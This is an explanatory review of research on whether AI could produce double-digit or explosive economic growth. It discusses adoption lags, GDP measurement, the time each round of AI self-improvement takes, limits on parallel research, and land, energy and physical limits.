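Even if people save enough and companies keep innovating, adopting new technology and building machines takes time. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) expect these lags to keep growth below 10 percent for the next 10 to 15 years. They are very optimistic about AI itself and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. They also show that such capabilities can produce double-digit growth in a textbook growth model. They still call 4 to 5 percent a "much more reasonable baseline", but say that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast.

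Moll and Imas recommend thinking about levels of income before growth rates. Most people would consider it extraordinary for an economy to double in 15 years, but that requires growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make the economy ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. They have also bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

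Also in September 2026, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presented three scenarios without attaching probabilities to them. It was published through the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic. Anton Korinek and Peter McCrory are economists at Anthropic, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), and Charles Jones is at Stanford.

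| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could do or help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
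| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The substantial scenario is close to Moll and Imas's baseline, so the two papers' results are closer than their headline numbers are. Most of the gap between 5 and 15 percent comes from how quickly companies adopt AI. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could contribute to 14 percent of the economy's tasks and that people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all work. The substantial scenario requires the 1.4 percent share to rise about ninefold in three and a half years, and the extreme scenario about 21-fold. The extreme scenario also assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people.

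However, the share of work done by AI does not alone determine growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations with a different model, in which growth can exceed 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks.

Moll and Imas list five conditions that they think must all hold for double-digit growth. AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what it automates, rather than shifting to goods that still depend on bottleneck tasks. Someone has to buy the extra output, and companies have to be willing to invest in producing it. AI must not cause cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain. Finally, automated research has to make technology improve explosively.

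The extreme scenario does not depend on the last condition, because research adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030 and nearly all the growth comes from using AI in production. Double-digit growth for a year or two therefore requires fewer conditions than Moll and Imas suggest.

Their condition about buyers is a bigger problem for the scenario. Workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, so nearly all of the increase in GDP goes to owners of capital, who would have to consume or invest it. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the possibility that job losses reduce demand and cause further job losses.

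### Where the machines would come from

The other important assumption concerns the supply of capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that savers and investors supply 3 percent more capital for every 1 percent by which AI raises its rental price, and do not model saving decisions. They take this relationship from earlier work that Moll co-wrote, but halve its long-run response of about 6 percent because capital takes time to accumulate. They say that even the 3 percent response exceeds what five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They defend it by arguing that AI mostly needs computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two.

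| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | Extreme scenario: GDP compared with no AI | Average wage | Capital stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21% | −9% | +34% |
| 3% | +32% | +10% | +56% |
| 6% | +37% | +18% | +67% |
| No limit | +43% | +30% | +82% |

These numbers would require enormous investment. Without AI, the capital stock in the model is worth about 3.5 years of GDP. Increasing it by 56 percent takes nearly two more years of GDP, almost all of it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. That is about half of GDP every year, on top of the quarter of GDP normally invested. Foreign savers could fund some of this, and cheaper chips could lower the cost, since the model doesn't distinguish chips from other capital. But even the first row of the table requires extra investment of about a third of GDP a year.

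Savers might also demand a much higher return than the 8.3 percent a year, after depreciation, that capital earns in the extreme scenario. With consumption growing 15 percent a year, the equation for savers implies a required return of about 32 percent if e is 2, or 17 percent if e is 1. These figures would be lower if consumption grew more slowly than GDP, as it could while investment surged. Korinek and colleagues recognise that linking returns to growth could raise the return substantially, and they plan to add this link in a later version. A higher required return would mean less capital and slower growth by 2030.

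This makes the extreme scenario hard to believe by 2030, even if AI itself improves that fast. It doesn't rule out similar growth ten years later, when there has been more time to invest. Moll and Imas's claim about the next 10 to 15 years therefore also depends on AI being adopted slowly.

Neither paper offers much evidence on whether an explosion would be Type I or Type II. The scenarios cover only cognitive work, which makes up 62 percent of what workers do. If AI automated only that work, growth would slow again once it had done so. Korinek and colleagues also leave out the feedback from new ideas to further automation, and state that their model cannot produce a singularity. Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. Slow adoption and investment hold back growth in the near term, but they do not prevent either type of explosion if the delays keep shrinking as machines improve.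 Minimum build times are a more serious obstacle because machines cannot shorten them.

### When GDP misses the explosion

GDP might not explode even if production did. Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by averaging the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. If people spend 20 percent of their money on a good and its quantity rises by 10 percent, it adds 2 percentage points to growth. When a good becomes so plentiful that people spend almost nothing on it, further increases in its quantity add little to measured growth.

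Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives an example with two goods. At first there is only food, and its quantity grows by 5 percent a year, so GDP does too. Then someone invents the string quartet. The number of performances eventually grows by 1 percent a year, while food production continues as before. People can enjoy only so much food, so they spend a growing share of their money on concerts, and GDP growth falls from 5 percent toward 1 percent. Banning string quartets would raise GDP growth even though it would leave everyone worse off.

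The same thing can happen if food production explodes. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of food and concerts. Concerts grow by 1 percent a year, while the growth rate of food rises with the square root of its quantity, so the quantity of food becomes infinite in year 40. The following results use a simple version of Trammell's assumptions about what people enjoy, in which the satisfaction from a quantity c of either good is 1 − 1/(1 + c).

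| Year | Quantity of food | Growth of food | Food's share of spending | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 50% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 4 | 10% | 39% | 4.5% |
| 30 | 16 | 20% | 18% | 4.5% |
| 36 | 100 | 50% | 4% | 2.9% |
| 39.6 | 10,000 | 500% | 0.04% | 1.2% |

Food undergoes a Type II explosion while GDP growth slows to little more than 1 percent.

In another of Trammell's examples, every good eventually becomes infinitely plentiful, each at a later date than the one before. People keep moving their spending to newer goods that are still scarce, and GDP growth stays constant forever. He compares this to books. Anyone can already have unlimited digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, but readers spend their money on new books.

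Trammell's problem differs from the usual argument about bottlenecks because it can arise even if machines do all the work, including performing string quartets. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP data can overstate AI's immediate contribution by counting huge capital outlays and understate its wider benefits. Better statistics could correct such errors, but they could not solve Trammell's problem, which arises because people change what they buy as they get richer.

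It is uncertain whether new goods would grow more slowly than old ones. Trammell gives two reasons to expect slower growth. Researchers have to divide their efforts among more products, and companies that learn by producing have little experience with a new product. But many new goods, such as semiconductors, have grown much faster than older ones.

Trammell's examples also leave out investment, which official GDP includes. If an economy kept spending a fifth of its output on machines, and the number of machines it produced doubled in a year, this alone would add about 20 percentage points to GDP growth. With a constant saving rate, an explosion in machine production would therefore show up in official GDP. It could stay hidden only if investment became a tiny share of spending, or if the explosion happened in something that required little investment.

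The way statisticians measure GDP therefore doesn't prevent either type of explosion in machines, ideas or particular goods, but it could keep such an explosion from appearing in the GDP figures. Trammell thinks there is about an even chance that GDP growth never exceeds ten times its current rate. This includes a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or historical artefacts, permanently holds it back. If machines do automate everything, his central guess is that growth will peak at a million or more times today's rate, though he thinks GDP could then grow more slowly than it does now.

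## The time each round of improvement takes

The equations behind the Type II explosions described so far are continuous, so an improvement speeds up further improvement the moment it occurs. In the six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues, for example, better software immediately does more software research. In reality, a company has to train a better model before the model can help design its successor, and a factory has to make a better chip before anyone can use it. Ord shows that if this delay cannot shrink toward zero, nothing becomes infinite at a finite date, however large each improvement is.

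### Growth in rounds

Ord compares the process to a microphone picking up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough for a continuous equation to describe the rise well, but in AI development a step can take months or years.

Ord calls the time it takes to go once around a feedback loop the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If A_n is the level of technology after n rounds and f(A_n) is the gain from the next round, then

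A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Suppose every round takes at least three months. Then at most 40 rounds fit into ten years. Each round adds a finite amount to a finite starting level, so A is still finite after ten years. The same reasoning works for any other date and any other minimum round length.

For example, suppose f(A) is A² and A starts at 1. In the continuous equation, A reaches infinity in the time one round takes. In rounds, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3.3 million, growing extremely fast but never reaching infinity.

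One might object that progress in AI does not come in jumps, because a company has many overlapping projects and something improves nearly every day. But each improvement still takes time to speed up later work. Ord also considers a smooth version, in which the rate of change depends on the level of technology a time T earlier:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

If T is fixed, this version cannot reach infinity at a finite date either.

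### Ord's theorem

Rounds can get shorter as technology improves, and infinity then becomes possible again. Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The durations of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

The first condition is necessary because, if the durations add up to infinity, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, and a finite number of finite gains cannot make A infinite. The second condition is necessary because A can never exceed its starting level plus the sum of all the gains.

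Now suppose both conditions hold, and call the total duration t*. Because the gains add up without limit, for any finite level, however high, some round takes A past it. Every round ends before t*, so A passes every finite level before t*.

Greatly exceeding one condition cannot make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. With time in years and A starting at 1, the first three rounds raise A to 2, 8 and 2,048, and the fourth raises it to a number with 620 digits. These four rounds take just over two years. Yet A never becomes infinite, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, has no finite sum.

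In another example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Both conditions hold, and A becomes infinite after about 101 years. But after 13 years and nearly a million rounds, A has grown by only about 14.

### Computers that design faster computers

The simplest example that meets both conditions comes from computing. Suppose computers do all the research needed to make computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The artificial researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

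2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

Speed becomes infinite after four years.

Ord takes this example from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), which differs in its details. In Solomonoff's version, the cost of computing halves every four years at first, and artificial researchers gradually join the human ones. If a year's spending at the initial price could buy as much research capacity as all human computer scientists have, the explosion reaches infinity after about five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes more than 20. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, but he thought research capacity was very likely to grow at least a hundredfold within those 11 years.

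Growth can reach infinity in a finite time even if speed does not double in every round. The roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest feedback that would still produce this. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that knowledge grows exponentially if total computing power rises in proportion to it. If computing power rises with the square of knowledge, because there are more computers and each is faster, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, placed the threshold for infinite growth only slightly above proportional growth, which agrees with the integral test.

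Infinitely many rounds of improvement can take a finite total time if computer speed grows fast enough from one generation to the next. Suppose the first generation takes two years to design its successor. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and the total grows without limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years.

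Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because people or machines still have to make and install the new computers.

| Year | Speed, no minimum | Speed, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | no value | 512 |
| 10 | no value | 540 million |

The two paths are identical for 45 months. After that, speed in the last column doubles every three months forever, or 16-fold a year. The minimum keeps the growth rate from rising further, which rules out both a Type I and a Type II explosion here.

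### What each round would have to add

A minimum duration for each round always rules out Type II, but it rules out Type I only if the percentage gain per round stops rising. The table shows the results of different gains per round when every round takes three months and A starts at 1.

| Effect of each round | A after 1 year | A after 2 years | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 | 5 | 9 | Linear |
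| Doubles A | 16 | 256 | Exponential |
| Doubles A, then multiplies it by 4, 8, 16 and so on | 1,024 | 69 billion | Type I |
| Adds A² | 1,806 | about 10^52 | Type I |

In the last row, growth speeds up from one doubling in three months at the start to the equivalent of about one a day in the eighth round. Ord warns against inferring from doubling times that shrink toward zero that growth will soon reach infinity, because a doubling time depends on both the length of a round (its generation time) and the gain from it. Shrinking doubling times can show that growth is superexponential, but it can be Type II only if generation times shrink too.

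A minimum build time also allows the Type I explosion in which machines make all the goods and technology improves at a steady rate. Suppose a machine takes a year to build, and technology has advanced until each machine produces enough in a year to build 100 new ones. The number of machines then grows 101-fold in a year. If new machines were built instantly and immediately helped build more, the number would grow by a factor of about 10^43. Growth is much slower with the delay, but it still accelerates without limit, because each machine produces enough to build more new ones as technology improves.

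Li and colleagues prove a similar result for AI software. In their model, new software takes a time D to reach the artificial researchers who use it, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the best software so far:

dA/dt = c × A(t)^φ × A(t − D)^λ

where c is a positive constant. Replacing A with B = A^(1−φ) simplifies this to

dB/dt = C × B(t − D)^q, with q = λ/(1 − φ)

where C is another constant and q is the return to research. During the first period of length D, the right-hand side depends only on values of B from before the start. These are finite, so B stays finite throughout the period. The same argument then applies to the next period, and the one after that. No value of q can make software quality infinite at a finite date.

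If q is above 1, the explosion is Type I, and in the long run the logarithm of A is multiplied by q every period D. In an illustration by Li and colleagues, q is 1.39 and software quality becomes infinite after 16.7 months if there is no lag. With a three-month lag and no progress before the start, software quality rises only about tenfold in those 16.7 months, and its logarithm eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Li and colleagues also prove that the lag keeps A finite when improvements arrive at random times, but they do not establish how fast A grows in that case.

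### Whether more researchers get more done

In the computer example with a three-month minimum, each round brings one doubling, no matter how much research the faster computers can do. In the model by Li and colleagues, a larger research force makes more progress in the same time. Which model is more realistic depends on how much research can happen in parallel.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, argues that standard growth models get this wrong. They allow for crowding, but they still imply that enough researchers could make progress as fast as anyone liked, even with today's tools. Trammell adds a limit:

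effective research = the smaller of R and P

R is the amount of research input available. P is the largest amount of that input that people or AI systems can currently usefully divide, coordinate and combine. Better "parallelization technology" raises P. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on the same project.

Part of the limit comes from experiments in which each step needs the result of the one before. More chips allow more experiments at once, but they do not shorten these chains of computation. Running every possible experiment at once is also impossible. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, and just storing them all with today's technology would take a cube more than 10^(1 trillion) kilometres wide.

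The other part is coordination, since a million AI researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. This may be much easier for them than for people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records. Trammell expects that replacing human researchers with AI could raise P a great deal, but only once. Raising it further would be a research problem like any other.

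The outcome depends on how fast P rises with technology, A. As a simplified illustration, suppose that λ is 1, φ is 0.5, R is proportional to A, and P is proportional to A^p. A initially grows by 50 percent a year, and if p is below 1, the limit matters from the start.

| How fast P rises | Outcome |
|---|---|
| As fast as R (p = 1) | Infinity after 4 years |
| More slowly than R (p = 0.75) | Infinity after 8 years |
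| Just fast enough for steady growth (p = 0.5) | 50% growth a year forever |
| More slowly still (p = 0.25) | Growth fades |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. His limit is less strict than a minimum generation time because technology can keep raising it. If the limit rises fast enough, a Type II explosion is still possible.

Because of this, an estimate of q, the returns to AI software research, above 1 is no longer enough to predict an explosion. The estimates come from a period when, Trammell thinks, a shortage of researchers usually mattered more than the limit on parallel work. If q is below 1, software still cannot explode on a fixed stock of chips.

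Nobody knows how fast P rises, and Trammell gives no estimate. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show the group size beyond which extra agents add little, and whether better coordination tools raise it.

AI could also speed up research without adding researchers, for example if each AI system became more intelligent or if a company trained its systems to think less alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. The limit on parallel work therefore weakens the main source of acceleration in most models of AI improving itself, but it doesn't weaken every source.

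### How long real rounds take

Any minimum generation time rules out a Type II explosion, even a minimum of one second. For the theorem to matter in practice, the minimum has to be long enough to slow growth early. Ord gives rough durations for several loops in AI development:

| What the loop improves | Time for one round |
|---|---|
| Scaffolding, the software that gives an AI model its tools and instructions | Seconds |
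| Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model | Months |
| The successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the most advanced chips | Decades |

An AI agent could redesign its own scaffolding thousands of times a day. Ord doubts that such fast loops would lead far, though they seem to avoid the problem. Scaffolding is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. The loop would then fail the theorem's second condition, because its gains would add up to a finite total.

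AI might also shorten the slower loops. Ord discusses a scenario by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which each generation of AI makes the next one slightly faster to train. If the speed gains continued without limit, the generation time could fall toward zero fast enough to cause a Type II explosion. Like Eth and Davidson, Ord expects training time to reach a minimum instead.

It is hard to believe that a round of training could take no time, but we don't know whether the minimum is a month or an hour. A fast loop could also matter more combined with slow ones than alone. The proof by Li and colleagues does not cover a system in which some feedback is instant and the rest is delayed. Ord proposes that governments consider requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training by reinforcement learning. These reports would show whether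 rounds were getting shorter, but not how short they could eventually become.

### How far growth gets before the minimum matters

Someone who uses a Type II model can accept all this and reply that growth only has to follow a hyperbola for a while, because capability could increase enormously in that time. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over the research, which would leave a lot of room for a temporary explosion.

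How much of this range the hyperbola could cover depends on how far generation times can fall. Suppose every round brings the same percentage gain, and progress follows the power law dA/dt = k × A^r. The duration of a round then has to fall in proportion to A^(r−1). If it can fall by a factor F before reaching the minimum, A can rise by a factor of

F^(1/(r−1))

The table shows the result when rounds take three months at the start.

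| r | Growth before a one-month minimum | Growth before a one-day minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3-fold | 90-fold |
| 1.39 | 17-fold | 100,000-fold |
| 1.1 | 59,000-fold | more than 10^19-fold |

The reply works best when r is only slightly above 1, because rounds then barely need to get shorter, but the acceleration is also weaker. With r at 1.39, as in Li and colleagues' illustration, a millionfold improvement would require rounds of about ten hours. Covering the whole 16 orders of magnitude would require rounds of less than five seconds, which seems implausible for anything that involves training a large model.

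These figures are too pessimistic if more artificial researchers can get more done in each round, since A could then follow the hyperbola for longer without such short rounds. The reply therefore depends on the same unknown as Trammell's analysis. A Type II model would become inaccurate early if research is hard to do in parallel and training cannot take much less than a month, but it could remain a good approximation through most of the range if research divides easily and rounds can shrink to hours.

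Ord finds it plausible that each round will bring a roughly constant percentage gain. Growth would then accelerate while AI shortened the rounds, and settle at a higher exponential rate once the rounds could get no shorter. That rate could still be dangerously fast. If automation made AI research ten times as fast and never sped it up again, each year would bring a decade of progress at today's pace.

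## Land, energy and physical law

Even if machines did all the work and every round of improvement were nearly instant, an economy would still need things that machines cannot make more of. Land is the usual example in economic models. Energy is more fundamental, because every physical process uses it. These limits rule out infinite output, but most are far enough away to allow a lot of accelerating growth first.

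### Adding land to the model

In the AK model, doubling the number of machines doubles output. This cannot hold if the machines need land and its supply is fixed. Trammell and Korinek therefore add land to a model in which machines can do all human work. If W is the amount of land and w is its share of income, the production function becomes

Y = (A × K)^(1−w) × W^w

If technology improves at a steady rate g, output growth settles at

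g × (1 − w)/w

With g at 2 percent, the economy grows at a steady 38 percent a year if landowners receive 5 percent of income and 18 percent a year if they receive 10 percent. Without land, the same economy would undergo a Type I explosion, so even a small share of income for land keeps growth steady.

If machines also do the research, the explosion can still be Type II. Full automation no longer guarantees it, because land now holds back the feedback between ideas and capital as human labour did before. If A is total factor productivity, the condition that the loop gain γ exceeds 1 becomes

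λ/(1 − φ) > w

The left side is the return to research, which Bloom and colleagues estimate at about 0.32 for the American economy. By that estimate, output becomes infinite at a finite date only if the exponent on land and anything else in fixed supply is below 0.32. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, state the same threshold in terms of the inputs that an economy can accumulate, which need a combined exponent above 0.68.

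All this assumes the Cobb-Douglas form. The next table compares it with two other cases. In each, output starts at 1 and land initially receives 5 percent of income.

| How well machines replace land | Output after a 1,000-fold increase in machines | If technology improves steadily | If machines also do the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily (ρ = 0.5) | 906 | Type I | Type II |
| Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | 708 | Steady growth | Type II if the return to research exceeds w |
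| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 19.6 | Ceiling of 20 | Ceiling of 20 |

When other inputs can easily replace land, limited land does not prevent the explosion. When land is a complement to those inputs, output approaches a ceiling, and landowners eventually receive nearly all income. Trammell and Korinek take this second case from a model by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in which wages fall toward zero because people and robots compete to work on the same scarce land.

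The ceiling in the last row follows from assuming that ideas improve only machines. But ideas such as better seeds and taller buildings also make land more productive. If ideas improve the use of land as much as they improve machines, the ceiling rises as ideas accumulate, but a Type II explosion then requires a return to research above 1, as it did when people made all the goods.

### How efficient machines can become

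An economy with a fixed supply of energy could still grow by using it better. For engines, there is little room left. A power plant that runs on heat cannot convert all of it into work. Carnot's theorem limits the share to

1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. A plant with steam at 600 °C and cooling water at 20 °C could convert at most 66 percent. If it already converts 40 percent, no invention can make it even twice as efficient at those temperatures. Aghion and colleagues contrast the modest gains in power plants with computers, which became about 100 billion times faster between 1943 and 2016.

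Other equipment is also close to its physical limits. Vinding points out in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that electric motors and pumps are already about 90 percent efficient, so the best possible motor would be only about a tenth better. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, the best iron and aluminium plants use at most about twice the energy that thermodynamics requires.

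Computation has much more room to improve. Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) applies this limit to AI chips. One joule can erase at most 3 × 10^20 bits, and a basic arithmetic operation requires about ten erasures, so a chip could perform at most 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13. Efficiency could therefore improve three-millionfold, or almost 22 doublings, which would take about 750 years at 2 percent a year and 57 years at 30 percent.

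Chips of the current kind could improve only about 200-fold, so most of that room for improvement depends on new kinds of hardware. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information, so reversible computers, which avoid destroying it, could in principle go further. Better software could also get more out of each operation, and Forethought estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, or 40 doublings.

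### Energy and the heat it leaves behind

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that this heat now averages 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse effect of human emissions is nearly 70 times as large. But waste heat would remain a problem even if nobody burned fossil fuels, since nuclear fission and fusion also release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei.

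Balbi and Lingam derive a simple formula for the warming:

warming / T = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − a) × S))^(1/4) − 1

Here T is the Earth's surface temperature without waste heat (about 288 kelvin), Q is the waste heat per square metre, a is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects (0.3) and S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (about 1,360 watts per square metre). Today's waste heat warms the planet by about 0.01 °C. Using 250 times as much energy would warm it by 3 °C, and using 11,000 times as much would bring the average surface temperature to the boiling point of water. The formula leaves out much of how the climate works, but if energy use grows exponentially, even a large error in the formula would only modestly change the dates when these temperatures are reached.

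Solar power adds less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. Perfect panels that reflected nothing would add about 0.3 units of heat for each unit of energy they supplied. But sunlight is also limited. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the world's energy use at 633 exajoules a year and the sunlight reaching the Earth at about 5.5 million, 8,600 times as much. Solar panels could not capture all of it, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates that covering all land with them would supply about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 300 times current energy use.

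The table shows how long energy use could grow before reaching each limit. Energy use doubles every 35 years at 2 percent growth and every 2.6 years at 30 percent.

| Limit | Increase from today | Doublings | Years at 2% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat from fuels warms the Earth by 3 °C | 250-fold | 8 | 280 | 21 |
| Solar panels cover all land | 300-fold | 8 | 290 | 22 |
| Use equals all sunlight reaching the Earth | 8,600-fold | 13 | 460 | 35 |
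| Waste heat from fuels brings the surface to 100 °C | 11,000-fold | 13 | 470 | 35 |
| Use equals the Sun's entire output | 19 trillion-fold | 44 | 1,540 | 117 |

New fuels do not change this much. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the deuterium in the oceans, a fusion fuel, holds more than 20 million times the energy of all remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. The deuterium would last about 1,000 years at 2 percent growth and 86 years at 30 percent. At either rate, the planet would become uninhabitable long before the fuel ran out.

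### Expansion into space

Energy use beyond the Earth would not heat the planet, and collectors around the Sun could in principle capture its entire output. Further growth in energy use would require other stars. Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years of expansion a civilisation can occupy at most a sphere with a radius of t light years. The sphere's volume, and roughly the number of stars in it, grows with the cube of time.

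Cubic growth slows in percentage terms, so the energy within reach can grow by at most about 3/t a year, where t is the number of years of expansion at the speed of light. That is 3 percent after a century and 0.3 percent after a thousand years. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that an economy growing at 2 percent a year would reach this limit after about 2,100 years, when the civilisation has a radius of about 150 light years. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would reach it after about 130 years, at a radius of 11 light years. That economy would outgrow the Sun's output and the speed-of-light limit within about 12 years of each other.

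### How much acceleration fits below the limits

These limits rule out both types of explosion in their literal form, at least for anything that needs energy. The energy supply cannot grow forever at a constant rate, let alone at the rising rate that even a Type I explosion requires.

Physical limits do not rule out a long period of accelerating growth before they are reached. In the earlier example, output in both economies initially grew by 2 percent a year. If energy use rises in proportion to output, the Type I economy's energy use equals all the sunlight reaching the Earth in year 116, when its output is growing by 20 percent a year. The Type II economy reaches the same level in year 98.9, when its annual growth rate is 186 percent and infinite output is about 13 months away. Capturing all the Sun's energy would let the Type I economy continue on its path for another 57 years and the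 Type II economy for nearly all of its remaining 13 months.

So the limits could leave a Type II model accurate for almost 99 of its 100 years, as far as energy is concerned.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that resources must eventually limit output, but complain that people who raise this objection seldom calculate when that would happen. Like Davidson, they define explosive growth as growth above 30 percent a year, and they review nine objections to it. They consider five "unlikely" to prevent such growth: regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, difficulty in getting AI to do what people intend, and flawed statistics. They consider the other four "very unlikely" to prevent it: research that is harder than expected, a preference for goods made by people, the failure of earlier technologies to accelerate growth, and fundamental physical limits.

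They calculate that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If output rose in proportion to built-up land, it could grow at 30 percent a year for about 16 years before all the habitable land was built up. Their energy figures allow roughly a thousandfold increase. Nachtrieb and Smith's allow much more, but at 30 percent growth the difference is only about eight years.

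They also estimate that computers on the Earth could perform 10^40 operations a year, enough for 10^17 virtual workers, or over ten million for every person alive. This would require much more efficient chips. Combined with Forethought's figures, the estimate implies that those workers would need about half the energy the world uses now if chips ran at Landauer's limit, but about 180 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth if they ran on today's chips.

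Erdil and Besiroglu are less sure about resource limits that are not fundamental. After farming began, the growth rate rose about thirtyfold before a new bottleneck, population, stopped the acceleration. From this single case they derive a 40 percent chance that another bottleneck would appear before the growth rate rose tenfold. They lower this estimate, partly because evidence from today's economy puts the combined exponent on labour and capital well above 0.68. Overall, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work.

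Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses official data on what 402 American industries buy from one another. It finds that a fully automated economy with 2017 production methods could double its physical output about every year. Cheap oil would run out after output had grown severalfold, and switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so growth would not slow much even if minerals became far more expensive.

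Some minerals might become scarce later. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates that known copper resources would run out once solar panels supplied about 85 times today's energy use, unless engineers replaced the copper with something else. The post also notes that an economy powered by solar panels cannot double much faster than a panel can generate the energy used to build it. This takes about a year with today's panels and could take about ten days with a thin, short-lived design. With that design, the energy system could double in ten days to a month after allowing for factories and delays. This maximum rate is far above 30 percent a year.

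### The critics' replies

FAI's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a think tank's reply to Erdil and Besiroglu, argues that the faster growth becomes, the sooner it must end. The energy table supports this, since 35 years of growth at 30 percent a year use up as much room for growth as 460 years at 2 percent. But the economy becomes just as large in either case, and 35 years is long enough to transform it. FAI also cites the historian Ian Morris, who doubts that the world has enough of the resources it uses now to produce 30 times as much. At 30 percent growth, a 30-fold increase takes only 13 years. But Morris concludes that the economy would have to change profoundly, which is compatible with further growth.

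FAI's stronger objection is that the 0.68 threshold relies on a return to research of 0.32, which FAI expects to fall toward zero without a major technological breakthrough. If the return fell to 0.1, fixed resources with an exponent of only 0.1 would prevent a Type II explosion. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) raises a related doubt, drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's argument that producing knowledge is costly and has diminishing returns. Standard models already include diminishing returns through φ, so the disagreement is about whether they will become more severe. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they might, but answer that output could still grow explosively for a time as AI workers multiplied, even without faster technological progress.

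Neither reply calculates a level of output at which resources would stop growth. The physical figures favour Erdil and Besiroglu, at least for the first few doublings of output. The figures give much less support to a century of growth at 30 percent a year, which would multiply output 250 billion times.

### Growth in value without more energy

Output can become more valuable without becoming larger. A better film may use no more electricity than a worse one. If people kept finding ways to get more value from the same energy and materials, the limits on physical production might not limit GDP.

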